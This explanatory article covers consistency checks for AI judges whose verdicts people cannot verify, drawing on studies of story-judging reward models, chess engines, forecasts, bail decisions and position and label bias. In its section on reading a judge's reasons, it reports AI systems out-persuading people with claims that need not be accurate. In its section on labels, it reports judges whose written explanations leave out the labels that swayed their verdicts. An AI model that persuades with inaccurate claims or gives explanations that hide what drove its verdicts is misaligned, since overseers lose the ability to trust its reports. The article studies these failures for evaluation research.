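# Consistency checks for AI judges whose verdicts humans cannot verify

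## Why can some verdicts of an AI judge not be checked by people?

An AI judge is a model that scores or compares items such as essays, plans of action or moral choices. Most AI judges today are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Developers use them to evaluate and train other models, and some people ask them directly for advice. On many tasks a person can check the judge's verdict against the correct answer (the ground truth), for example by working out a sum or running a computer program's tests. AI judges also give verdicts on tasks where nobody can do this.

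Story writing is one example. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe a judge of fiction that they built at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The judge receives character profiles, the plot so far, an outline of what should happen next and two candidate continuations. It writes an analysis of both, covering qualities such as plot, originality and emotional pull, and names the better one. The team used these verdicts to train a second model to write stories. For each prompt, this model produced a group of stories. The training program picked one at random as a reference, and the judge compared each of the others with it. Stories received a reward of +1 for beating the reference and −1 for losing to it. Training made the writing model more likely to produce the kind of story that had received +1, so if the judge overrates a certain kind of ending, the writing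 model will learn to write it.

On a test set of 500 pairs, the judge picked the same story as professional screenwriters 68.3% of the time, where chance would give about 50%. The training also seems to have worked, since human readers preferred the resulting stories to those from the same writing model before this training in 72.4% of comparisons across 300 new prompts. But agreement with screenwriters does not establish that the judge's verdicts are correct. When they disagreed, the judge may have been wrong, the screenwriter may have been wrong, or there may have been no correct answer. Li and colleagues call a single ground truth "meaningless" in creative writing, and they acknowledge that their judge reflects the preferences of the particular people who labelled its training data.

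### Scoring one item, choosing between two

AI judges usually either score a single item or pick one of two. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds on 1,133 prompts, each with four stories. Four language models had voted on the best story for each prompt, and people had verified the result. Where the models strongly disagreed, people had ranked the stories themselves. A scoring model got a prompt right if it gave its highest score to the preferred story. The best existing model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, got 66.3% of prompts right. Four of the eight purpose-built reward models, which are trained to produce scores used as training rewards, did worse than the 25% expected from guessing.

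Scores are easy to use because they already form a ranking, but their meaning is less clear. *UniCreative* (2026), a paper on training models for creative writing, points out that "8/10" is ambiguous without a fixed reference, because it depends on what else the judge would call an eight, and the scale may drift from one prompt to the next. Choosing between two items avoids this problem and is closer to how people judge writing. However, a choice doesn't show whether both stories are bad, and someone has to turn many separate choices into a ranking or a reward. The random reference at Alibaba is one way to do this, but it is rough because a mediocre story earns +1 against a weak reference and −1 against a strong one.

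### Why the answer may be out of reach

Sometimes the judge is better at the task than anyone who might check it. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses chess as its example. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, plays above human level and rates any position with a number between −1 (the player to move will lose) and 1 (the player to move will win). People can see whether the engine wins its games, but they can't tell whether it should have rated a particular position 0.3 or 0.6, because every human who might correct it is a weaker player.

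Other verdicts cannot be checked because the outcome is unknown, even if the judge is not especially able. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to forecast future events, nobody could check the answers until the events had either happened or failed to happen. Waiting does not always help. If a court jails a suspect because its software predicts that he will commit another crime, nobody can find out whether he would have done so if released.

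Finally, people may not agree that there is a correct answer. Fluri and colleagues observe that people often disagree about the right legal decision, especially when they care about fairness as well as accuracy. People may disagree in the same way about which of the two stories is better. Both questions are evaluative, meaning they are about how good, beautiful or right something is rather than about facts.

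Being unable to find an answer is different from doubting that one exists. A rating of a chess position is right or wrong whether or not anybody can tell, and a stronger player could in principle correct it. A forecast will come true or it will not. Even the question about the jailed suspect is about what a person would have done. Fluri and colleagues' method assumes that the ground truth is "unknown (but it exists)". It is not obvious that a cleverer reader or the passage of time would settle the dispute over the two stories, which is partly about whether there is a right answer. Disagreement alone does not show that there is none, since people also disagree about chess positions and some of them are simply mistaken. Philosophers have long argued over whether taste and morality resemble chess in this respect. The claim that a judge got a verdict wrong therefore has a clear meaning in chess,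 but its meaning in fiction is contested.

A single verdict can have all of these problems at once. For example, a judge that ranks research plans may draw on more scientific knowledge than the people reading its rankings have, the plans may take ten years to produce results, and the readers may disagree about which results are worth having.

### Reading the judge's reasons

Readers may not be able to use a judge's written explanation to check its verdict, even if writing the explanation made the verdict better. The Alibaba judge explains its verdicts, and writing out an analysis appears to improve them. A conventional reward model that Li and colleagues trained from the same base model, which produced only a score, agreed with the screenwriters 54.1% of the time.

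Part of the difficulty is that the judge learned its reasons from another model. The screenwriters who labelled the training data recorded only which story they preferred, so Li and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write the analyses. From more than 4,000 pairs, they kept the roughly 1,400 on which Gemini agreed with the screenwriter and picked the same story whichever of the two came first. They then trained their judge to imitate Gemini's analyses. A second round of training rewarded the judge when its verdict matched the label and penalised it when it did not. The analysis was not scored, so a muddled analysis that ended in the right choice did as well as a perceptive one. The judge writes its analysis before its verdict, and the analysis may well shape the verdict, but no step in the training tested whether the analysis was true of the story or gave the considerations that actually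 decided the verdict.

Even if an AI judge's stated reasons are the ones behind its verdict, a reader who cannot assess the verdict often cannot assess the argument for it either. A weak chess player, for example, gains little from a fifteen-move line that supposedly justifies the rating of a position. Such a reader tends to rely on how convincing the explanation sounds, and there is now good evidence that this is a poor guide. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with AI systems or with human persuaders, including world-champion debaters. In the first experiment, on UK policy, the AI systems shifted opinion 4.6 percentage points further than the elite debaters did.

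Hackenburg and colleagues then looked at what made the conversations persuasive. They compared 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI. The number of fact-checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation between groups in how much listeners were persuaded, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false also had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

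This evidence concerns policy arguments from systems instructed to persuade online survey participants, not experts reading a judge's rationale, and the link between claims and persuasion is a correlation. A judge that nobody has trained to persuade may well give better reasons. But its argument can still be both convincing and incorrect, and the person it convinces may not notice the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues could count the false claims only because an automated system could look up claims about policy on the web. An assertion that a story's ending earns its sadness can't be checked that way.

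### What the verdicts themselves can show

That leaves the verdicts, which one can study much as one would study the readings of an instrument. Imagine a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy. Someone who weighs 70 kg steps on it five times and reads 72 every time. The scale has perfect reliability, which is the stability of a measurement when someone repeats it, and it is wrong on every occasion. Macmillan's *Measurements, accurate and inaccurate*, part of a statistics textbook, gives the general formula:

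measured value = true value + bias + random error

This scale has a bias of 2 kg and no random error. Repeated weighing would reveal random error, because the readings would vary, but it can't reveal the bias, which is the same in every reading. The owner needs an object of known weight to find the bias, and people who cannot check an AI judge's verdicts have no equivalent of that object.

Validity is whether a measurement captures what its user wants to measure. Writers disagree about whether a scale that always reads too high is valid. A teaching page from the University of Texas Medical Branch treats a blood pressure cuff that always reads high as a problem of validity. Macmillan calls such a scale biased but valid, since it does measure weight, and keeps "not valid" for cases like that of Paul Broca, a nineteenth-century professor of surgery. Broca filled skulls with lead shot and weighed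 the shot, which gave him dependable measurements of skull volume. Scholars of the time took skull volume to indicate intelligence, but the two turned out to be unrelated.

The distinction matters for judges that rank. A scale that adds two kilograms to everybody still puts people in the right order, and so would a judge that scored every story too high by the same amount. A judge that inflates only some scores can get the order wrong. Xia and colleagues report that existing reward models tend to favour machine-written stories over human-written ones, and this error does not cancel out when the two are ranked together. Broca's mistake would be worse still, because a judge might measure fluency very consistently while everyone using it believed it was measuring quality.

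In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that an AI judge can give stable verdicts and still miss changes that matter. They asked seven judges to decide whether scientific claims went further than the evidence allowed, then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the wording or format. Others, according to human annotators, changed how far the claim overreached, for instance by turning an improvement "in this basin" into one "in all basins". Chen and colleagues set the cut-off between verdicts so that the judges kept their verdicts after at least 90% of the harmless edits. At that setting, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the harmless edits, which on its own would make them look excellent, but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered.

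Psychologists encountered a version of this problem in people long before there were AI judges. Dunwoody (2009), in *Introduction to the special issue*, describes how Kenneth Hammond, who studied human judgment, distinguished two standards for evaluating judgments. Correspondence is whether judgments match the facts, such as whether forecasts come true and diagnoses are right, however the person reached them. Coherence is whether judgments follow the rules of logic or probability and fit with one another, whether or not they are accurate. Someone who gives a fair coin a 90% chance of heads and a 10% chance of tails is coherent but wrong. Hammond argued that the choice of standard largely decides the result, since people often look irrational when judged on coherence and quite capable when judged on correspondence. The relationship between the two seems to vary in practice. Dunwoody introduces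 a study of golf putting in which measures of each were strongly correlated, and a paper on engineering design which argues that more coherence does not guarantee more correspondence.

Hammond also saw that a researcher might have to settle for coherence because, for some problems, "no test of empirical accuracy may be available in principle or fact". No such test is available in practice for the rating of a chess position or the future of a jailed suspect, and there may be none even in principle for which of two stories is better.

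Coherence can be tested in all of these cases. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to make bail decisions, it sometimes denied a suspect bail but granted it after they added a crime to his record. This is a mistake whether or not we know the right decision. A consistency check looks for such mistakes by comparing a judge's verdicts on related inputs with each other instead of with an answer key. It is unclear how much the results should affect our trust in the judge. If the story judge passes every check anyone can devise, that might be a reason to let it train the next writing model, or it might show only that its taste, good or bad, is steady. If it fails, nobody can say which of its verdicts was the mistake, so it is hard to know how much trust it should lose.

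## How can a check find errors without an answer key?

A consistency check relies on something people know about the correct answers without knowing the answers. In 2023, nobody knew Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. But a team must survive the group stage to win the tournament, so Argentina's chance of surviving it had to be at least as high as its chance of winning. A model that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage would have been wrong about at least one of them.

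Fluri and colleagues, who use this example, turn the reasoning into a general method:

1. Find inputs that stand in some relation P, which people can verify. In the example, P is that the first event cannot happen without the second.
2. Work out a relation Q that must then hold among the correct answers. Here, the second probability must be at least as high as the first.
3. Put each question to the model separately and see whether its answers satisfy Q.
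4. If they do not, at least one of the answers is wrong, although nobody can tell which.

In symbols, where *f* is the model and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the inputs, a consistent model satisfies

P(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) ⟹ Q(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …)

The simplest checks test invariance, which means that the judge gives the same verdict when only irrelevant features of the input change. Others test whether answers move in the right direction. For instance, a model's forecast of the men's 100-metre world record for a later year should never be slower than its forecast for an earlier one.

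### The method's origin in software testing

Software engineers have used this kind of reasoning since the 1990s. Testers normally need an "oracle", something that can verify whether a program's output is correct (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*). Sometimes no oracle exists, or using one is impractical. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed running the program again on a related input and comparing the two outputs.

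One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, a tester can hardly confirm that no shorter route exists. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from *x* to *y* equals the shortest distance from *y* to *x*. The tester can run the program again with the start and destination swapped, and if the two distances differ, the program has a bug. This rule fails on a network with one-way streets, where a difference would not prove that the program has a bug.

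Follow-up tests can also expose a bug when the original answer is correct. Another program in the same paper searches a sorted list and correctly finds 25 in sixth place among 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25 and 40. Searches for the neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40, fail because the program skips an entry whenever it moves to the right half of the list.

Testers now apply the method to language models. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) recommends it for software built on these models because the developers usually have no labelled data for testing. For *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 rules of this type from the literature and used 36 of them to run about 560,000 tests on three language models.

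All of this assumes, as Fluri and colleagues do, that there is a true answer. The network, for example, has a shortest route whether or not anyone finds it. Q is a claim about the correct answers, so if there are none, verdicts that break Q may be odd or inconvenient, but they do not show that the judge got an answer wrong. The results of a check cannot support this assumption either. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) states that logical consistency "cannot sense the presence of unknown answer keys". A judge could rank a thousand stories without contradicting itself even if no story were really better than any other.

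### How much error a violation proves

Suppose a judge must give one of two verdicts, exactly one of which is correct. Someone asks it each question twice, in equivalent forms, and the verdict flips in a share *f* of the pairs. Each flipped pair contains one right verdict and one wrong one. If the verdict flips in 20 pairs out of 100, at least 20 of the 200 verdicts, or 10%, are wrong. In general, the error rate over these verdicts is at least *f*/2.

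Cycles allow a similar calculation. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking fits all three preferences, so if the items have a true ranking, at least one of the comparisons is wrong. If no two triples have a comparison in common and a share *c* of them form cycles, the error rate over their comparisons is at least *c*/3. When triples overlap, one mistake can count several times. For example, suppose a judge compares every pair of ten stories and makes only one mistake, preferring the tenth-best to the best. That mistake creates eight cycles, one with each story in between.

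With numerical ratings, the size of a disagreement also sets a minimum for the larger error. If two equivalent chess positions receive ratings 0.6 apart, at least one rating must be off by 0.3 or more, whatever the true value is.

These are all lower limits, because a verdict that stays the same may be right both times or wrong both times. A judge that always prefers the worse story has an error rate of 100% but no violations. It never flips, and its ranking contains no cycles because it is the true ranking reversed. Flips also put an upper limit of 1 − *f*/2 on the error rate, because each flipped pair contains one correct verdict. But this limit is lowest for the least consistent judges, and for a judge that never flips it is 100%.

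Tests of recent models illustrate these limits. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025), since updated with newer models, includes three tests that pair yes-or-no statements about images with their negations. Qwen-2.5-VL-72B gave the same answer every time, so *f* was 100%, both limits were 50%, and exactly half of its answers were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did well on the benchmark overall, contradicted itself in up to 87% of pairs, so at least 43.5% of its answers on the worst test were wrong. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better, contradicting themselves in fewer than 10% of pairs, but that alone proves only that their error rates were between almost 0% and almost 100%.

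An answer key shows how many errors a consistency check misses. In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six models logic problems from existing benchmarks, along with a logically equivalent rewrite of each. For example, "all birds can fly" became "anything that cannot fly is not a bird". GPT-5.2 changed its answer in 26.8% of 3,091 pairs. At least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong, which proves an error rate of at least 13.4%. According to the benchmarks' labels, the model got both versions right in 56.8% of pairs, so it must have given the same wrong answer twice in the remaining 16.4%. Together, these figures imply that at least 29.8% of its answers were wrong. Without the answer key, the check would have proved fewer than half of the errors.

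Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the model with the fewest violations, changed its answer in 20.8% of pairs. By the same arithmetic, it was consistently wrong in 18.2%, slightly more often than GPT-5.2.

### Chess

Fluri and colleagues first tried their method on Leela Chess Zero, the engine whose ratings no human is strong enough to correct. The rules of chess make some positions equivalent, and the engine should rate these positions equally. They ran four checks:

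- **Board transformations.** Pawns and castling are the only things that give a chessboard a direction. Without them, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.
- **Position mirroring.** White gets Black's set-up and Black gets White's, with everything else adjusted to match.
- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change who is winning.
- **Recommended moves.** A rating is supposed to assume best play, so it should stay about the same after the engine's own preferred move.

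They used 400,000 positions from master-level games for the last three checks. Pawnless positions are rare in such games, so for the first check they generated 200,000 of them at random, transformed each in seven ways and recorded the largest difference in rating. The table gives the share of positions in which the ratings differed by more than a given amount, on the engine's scale from −1 to 1.

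| Check | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Large violations were rare, but some were serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to deliver checkmate.

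Letting the engine search further reduced violations, but less than proportionally. With eight times as much search, violations of the recommended-move check became between 3 and 6.6 times rarer, depending on how large a difference counted as a violation.

Searching deliberately for large violations found more of them than random sampling did. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and recombined the positions that had produced the largest disagreements. They ran it on a version of Leela with four times the usual search. Differences above 0.75 appeared in 0.09% of the positions it examined, compared with 0.01% of random positions. In two repeat runs, the rates were 0.2% and 0.08%. The algorithm found fewer differences above 0.05 than random sampling did, because it selected for large ones. This kind of search can show that bad errors exist, but not how common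 errors are in ordinary use, because it picks the positions on which the engine does worst.

The chess result matters because the person running the check does not have to be good at chess. A beginner can understand that swapping the colours leaves the same game. If the engine rates the two versions very differently, the beginner has found an error that a grandmaster might not have recognised in either rating alone. Even a strong engine can make such errors, because a game involves many decisions and a few bad ratings need not make it lose. An AI judge could likewise be better than any human expert on average and still make mistakes that a non-expert can prove.

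It is less clear that such errors are faults worth fixing. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues repeated an earlier study that had found many inconsistencies in Stockfish, another superhuman engine. The earlier study included randomly generated positions, and the engine searched only ten half-moves ahead. They reproduced its results, then found far fewer inconsistencies on positions from real games and with deeper search. For any given position, the inconsistencies disappeared beyond some depth. They traced most of them to the order in which Stockfish examines legal moves, and concluded that this was a feature of how modern engines search rather than a bug.

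Martin and colleagues show that an inconsistency can come from a calculation that stopped too early. An error that disappears with more computation is less worrying than one that stays, but it is still an error. In one position from a game by the former world champion Magnus Carlsen, the chess engine Stockfish gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns when looking 20 half-moves ahead. With the colours swapped, Black should have had the same advantage, but Stockfish gave Black 2.17 pawns, which is usually enough to win, so at least one of the two ratings was badly off.

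Fluri and colleagues' own tests of Stockfish support the same conclusion. They compared a version that evaluates positions with a neural network and one that uses an older, hand-written method, giving each enough search to match Leela's playing strength. The neural version's ratings of mirrored positions differed by more than 0.25 in 4.7% of cases, compared with 1.4% for the older version. The older version needed about fifty times as much search to reach that strength, and when they cut its search to the neural version's amount, its rate rose to 4.5%. Two engines of equal strength can therefore differ considerably in consistency, and here the amount of search seems to explain most of the difference.

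### Forecasts

Fluri and colleagues ran their forecasting experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken. For the negation check, they took 175 questions about the future and asked each model for the probability of each event and of its opposite. One pair asked whether women would hold more than half of the seats in the US Senate in 2035, and whether they would hold half or fewer. The two answers should add up to 100%. The total was off by more than 20 percentage points in 52.6% of pairs for GPT-3.5-turbo and 10.9% for GPT-4.

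The Bayes' rule check uses four questions at a time. Take the chance that the Republicans would win both the presidency and the popular vote in 2024. One can calculate it by multiplying the chance that they win the presidency by the chance that, if they do, they also win the popular vote. One can also start from the popular vote. Both routes must give the same result:

Pr(A) × Pr(B | A) = Pr(B) × Pr(A | B)

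Here GPT-4 had strong violations in 58.8% of 51 sets of questions, only slightly better than its predecessor's 68.6%. Fluri and colleagues suggest that more complex checks could keep finding mistakes after models have learned to pass simple ones.

GPT-4's rates of strong violations on Bayes' rule and negation are not directly comparable, so a rate more than five times higher on Bayes' rule does not mean it was that much worse at it. Both checks used a cut-off of 0.2, but the measure for Bayes' rule is a square root, so its cut-off corresponds to a gap of only 0.04 between the two products. Comparing the two models on the same check is sounder. GPT-4 also had a lower rate of strong violations than the other model on the two remaining checks, with 16.0% against 42.0% on quantities that can only rise or only fall over time, and 12.5% against 30.8% on reworded questions.

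Some inconsistency could be random, since a language model may give different answers to the same question. To reduce this randomness, Fluri and colleagues asked each question several times and used the median answer. They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo the same question word for word four times, and found strong violations in 6% of cases, compared with about 30% when the wording changed.

Even a clear violation may reveal little about what went wrong. In its worst answers on the negation check, GPT-3.5-turbo had often missed the word "not", or had reasoned correctly and then reported the probability of the opposite event. These reading and reporting errors need not reflect the model's knowledge of the world. Prompting the models to be consistent reduced negation violations, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to other checks. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024)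 later tested further rules, such as that two events together can't be more likely than either alone.

### Bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether each of 1,560 real suspects should get bail, based on their records. They also created ten variants of each suspect, five with a better criminal record and five with a worse one. For 78 suspects (5%), the model switched to denying bail when the record improved or to granting it when the record worsened.

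The model could also answer that it was undecided, and the 78 violations include moves to or from that answer. Only ten were reversals between granting and refusing bail. In three of these, the model refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to one with a worse record. In the other seven, it granted bail to the original suspect but refused it to one with a better record. Each case involved eleven answers, so the 78 violations prove that at least 78 of 17,160 answers were wrong, or about 0.5%. The low rate doesn't show that the decisions were good. Fluri and colleagues think the model probably applied simple rules, because each description contained only a few facts, and they note that simple rules can be consistent without being legally correct.

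The bail check also relies on a different kind of premise from the others. The rules of chess guarantee that a mirrored position is equivalent, and the laws of probability guarantee that the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%, but the premise that a worse record should never help a suspect is a principle of justice. Earlier researchers had asked whether the suspect would reoffend. Fluri and colleagues found similar inconsistencies when they asked that question too, but they could not rule out that, past some point, an extra crime might make reoffending less likely. In their main experiment they asked instead whether the suspect *should* be released, because they thought it plainly unfair for an extra crime to help. Almost everyone would agree, but the violations count as errors only for people who accept the principle.

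### False alarms and missed errors

A check is sound if every violation proves a real error, and complete if it catches every error. Fluri and colleagues aimed for soundness and accepted that they would miss errors. Looser rules catch more errors but also raise false alarms, so someone must examine each violation.

A check can easily become unsound if P is slightly wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a test of language models on chess positions reflected from left to right. The reflection moves the kings to a file from which they cannot castle, so the two positions are strictly equivalent only if neither player could castle in the original. At least one player could castle in 349 of the 500 pairs. The researchers kept a pair only if Stockfish rated the two positions within 0.8 of a pawn of each other, which makes the check reasonable but not exact. Swapping the colours instead, as Fluri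 and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

Consistency checks are harder to design for ordinary language, because a small change of wording can change the meaning. Zhou and colleagues give the example of replacing "car" with "vehicle" in "my car has four wheels". Only the original sentence implies that the speaker owns a car, so a model is right to change its answer. To avoid this, they altered the problems in formal logic first and had a language model translate the results back into English. They then audited 360 of the violations and found only five false alarms, or 1.4%. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because people examined only the 54 cases that GPT-5.4 had flagged for changes of meaning.

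Other checks are less reliable. *Physics as the label for measuring and correcting materials reasoning* (2026) tests models' claims about materials against physical constraints. Human reviewers confirmed between 77.2% and 95.3% of the violations that the automated check flagged, depending on the constraint. The rest were false alarms, which must be subtracted before calculating the minimum error.

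Missed errors are harder to deal with, because nobody can count them without an answer key. One violation proves that a judge is inconsistent, but passing any number of tests does not prove that it is consistent, let alone correct. The result also depends on which changes the tester tries. In a second legal experiment, Fluri and colleagues used a small language model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. They took 500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and reworded one fact at a time. When they picked the fact at random, the prediction rarely changed, and only when it had started close to 50%. When they reworded the fact to which the model gave the most weight, half of its predictions of "no violation" flipped.

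## Does the judge give the same verdict when nothing relevant has changed?

A tester can check whether a judge's verdict stays the same by repeating the question, swapping the order of two items, changing labels or layout, rewording the question, or rewording the item being judged. The results get harder to interpret in roughly that order, because it becomes less obvious that nothing relevant has changed.

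### Asking again

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a judge may answer an identical request differently the second time. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how often this happens with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each judge compared two good answers to the same question 50 times, for 29 questions on subjects from mathematics to ethics. Yagubyan then calculated a flip rate for each question, which is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one:

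flip rate = 1 − (number of times the judge gave its most common verdict ÷ number of trials)

The average was 13.6%, but most questions were well below that. The median was 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini. For each judge, eight of the 29 questions exceeded 20%. GPT-4.1-mini reached 56% on one reasoning question, which was possible only because it could also declare a tie.

Two runs disagree more often than the flip rate might suggest. If a judge picks one answer 80% of the time and the other 20%, its flip rate is 20%, but two runs will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If the question has one correct verdict, the flip rate is also the judge's minimum error rate on that question, because even if the majority verdict is correct, the others are wrong. Yagubyan counts every verdict outside the majority as incorrect, which assumes that the majority is right.

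A majority vote over several runs reduces the noise. A single run matched the majority verdict of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and it took a vote over 11 runs to match it 95% of the time. But voting can't remove a bias that is present in every run.

Another remedy is to turn down the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. At a temperature of zero, the flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan suspects that small numerical differences in how the servers process requests cause the remaining flips. But Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so the change in order may have caused some of the flips.

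The judges also scored each answer 50 times on a ten-point scale. Variation between runs accounted for 44.7% of the variance in these scores, but Yagubyan had deliberately chosen answers of similar quality, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4, so there was little real difference between them. The same noise, a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, would matter much less for a set of essays that ranged from terrible to excellent.

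### A human baseline from wine tasting

Human experts are not very consistent on questions of taste either. In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, Hodgson (2008) analysed four years of results from a competition that tested its 65 to 70 judges each year. Each panel of four judges tasted 30 wines, including three samples poured from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges scored the identical samples within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave them scores ranging from Bronze to Gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked.

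A later paper, *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges*, turned this into a test. It calculated a judge's chance of passing by luck under stricter and looser definitions of "similar" scores, then applied the test to the results of a major competition. Few judges passed, and many of those who failed had long experience in the wine industry.

These figures are not directly comparable with Yagubyan's, because awarding one of several medals leaves more room for disagreement than choosing between two answers. The three samples also came at different points in the flight, after different wines, so part of the inconsistency may have come from the order of tasting. But the wine studies do show that human judges can also be inconsistent, and they suggest that experience doesn't guarantee consistency.

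### Swapping the order

To test for position bias, the tester shows the judge items A and B, then B and A. A judge that responds only to content picks the same item both times, while one that responds only to position switches items because it picks the same slot.

Some verdicts will change at random, so the tester also has to repeat the request without swapping anything. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which tests a model called JEV on replications of political science studies, includes both measurements. JEV picked a different winner in only 1.4% of 493 repeated requests. When the order was swapped, it picked a different winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another, so most of these changes must be due to order.

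In the first study, JEV leaned towards whichever statement came second. In the second study it had almost no overall lean, although it flipped about as often, because flips in the two directions nearly cancelled out. Position bias therefore needs two numbers. Suppose a judge picks the first slot in both orders for a share *a* of pairs, and the second slot in both orders for a share *b*. If there are no ties,

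flip rate = *a* + *b*

share of verdicts for the first slot = ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports only how far the second number was from ½, for 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots. The distance ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model. By the formulas above, Qwen must have flipped on at least 38.4% of pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro must have flipped on at least 0.4%, but it could have flipped far more often if it did so almost equally in both directions. *Judging the Judges*, by Shi, Ma and colleagues, avoids this ambiguity by measuring repetition stability, position consistency and preference fairness separately, for 15 judges and over 150,000 evaluations. The separate measures are needed because a judge can be highly repeatable and still favour one position.

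The direction of the bias varies from judge to judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined pairs of summaries for which a judge favoured the same position after the order was swapped. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second 794 times and whichever came first only once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked the second 68 times and the first 38 times, and GPT-4o-mini picked the second 273 times and the first 27 times. Yagubyan reports the opposite bias for GPT-4o-mini, with the answer labelled A winning the majority on 21 of the 29 questions. But GPT-4o-mini had written all of those A answers, so the result may reflect a preference for its own writing, as Yagubyan acknowledges.

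Larger models generally do better. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and found that Llama 3 8B gave inconsistent verdicts in 76.2% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 25.3%. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models which reason at length before answering are "almost immune" to position bias, but it tested them on multiple-choice questions and collections of documents. The evidence from judging is less encouraging. *Reliability without Validity* predicted that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 would all have a bias below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

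*Tampered ML* (2026) shows that order can change a capable judge's verdict even when the judge is able to tell the items apart. Models had to choose between a machine learning study design and a copy with a planted flaw. They often picked the original in only one of the two orders, usually when it came first. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible position effects. When it chose correctly in only one order, its explanation for that choice identified the planted flaw 92.0% of the time, according to a second model that checked the explanations.

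### Changing labels or layout

Judges also respond to labels that say where an answer came from. In an experiment described in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), researchers labelled answers as coming from an expert, a human, a language model or an unknown source, then swapped the labels without changing the answers. Swapping "expert" and "unknown" changed how often judges picked the first answer by up to 18 percentage points, and swapping "human" and "unknown" changed it by 7 points. Judges also favoured answers labelled as recent. Their written explanations almost never mentioned the labels, so reading the explanations would not have revealed the effect.

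If one answer is better, swapping the labels doesn't change which one, so a judge that changes its verdict after the swap must have been wrong once. The judge may still have been reasonable, because expert authorship is some evidence of quality when the judge can't verify an answer itself, and a recent date matters for a question about current events. A developer who wants the judge to assess only the text can leave the labels out.

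The arrangement of the prompt matters too. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) varied the order of the categories on a rating scale, and the order and placement of the worked examples. For six models, the effects were distinguishable from the variation between repeated runs.

Layout changes should be the easiest for a judge to ignore, but a test of them is hard to interpret without knowing how often verdicts change when the same request is repeated. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing tool built at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The tool repeats requests, adds blank lines, spaces or indentation, and paraphrases texts or rewrites them at a different length. The team tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, with about ten items per test. The table gives the average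 share of verdicts that matched an expected label.

| Material | Identical repeats | Layout changes | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays, scored 1 to 6 | 37.5% | 35.0–52.5% | 60.0% |
| Harmful content, mostly yes or no | 68.2% | 50.0–61.7% | 71.7% |
| Security and public safety risks, mostly yes or no | 83.3% | 72.5–82.5% | 57.5% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that format changes disrupt judges more than paraphrase does. The judges did poorly on the essays after layout changes, but they did no better on average when the essays stayed the same, so these results are no evidence that layout affected the scores. On the security material, layout made little difference, while paraphrase lowered the match by about 26 points. With so few items, only a gap of about that size deserves much attention.

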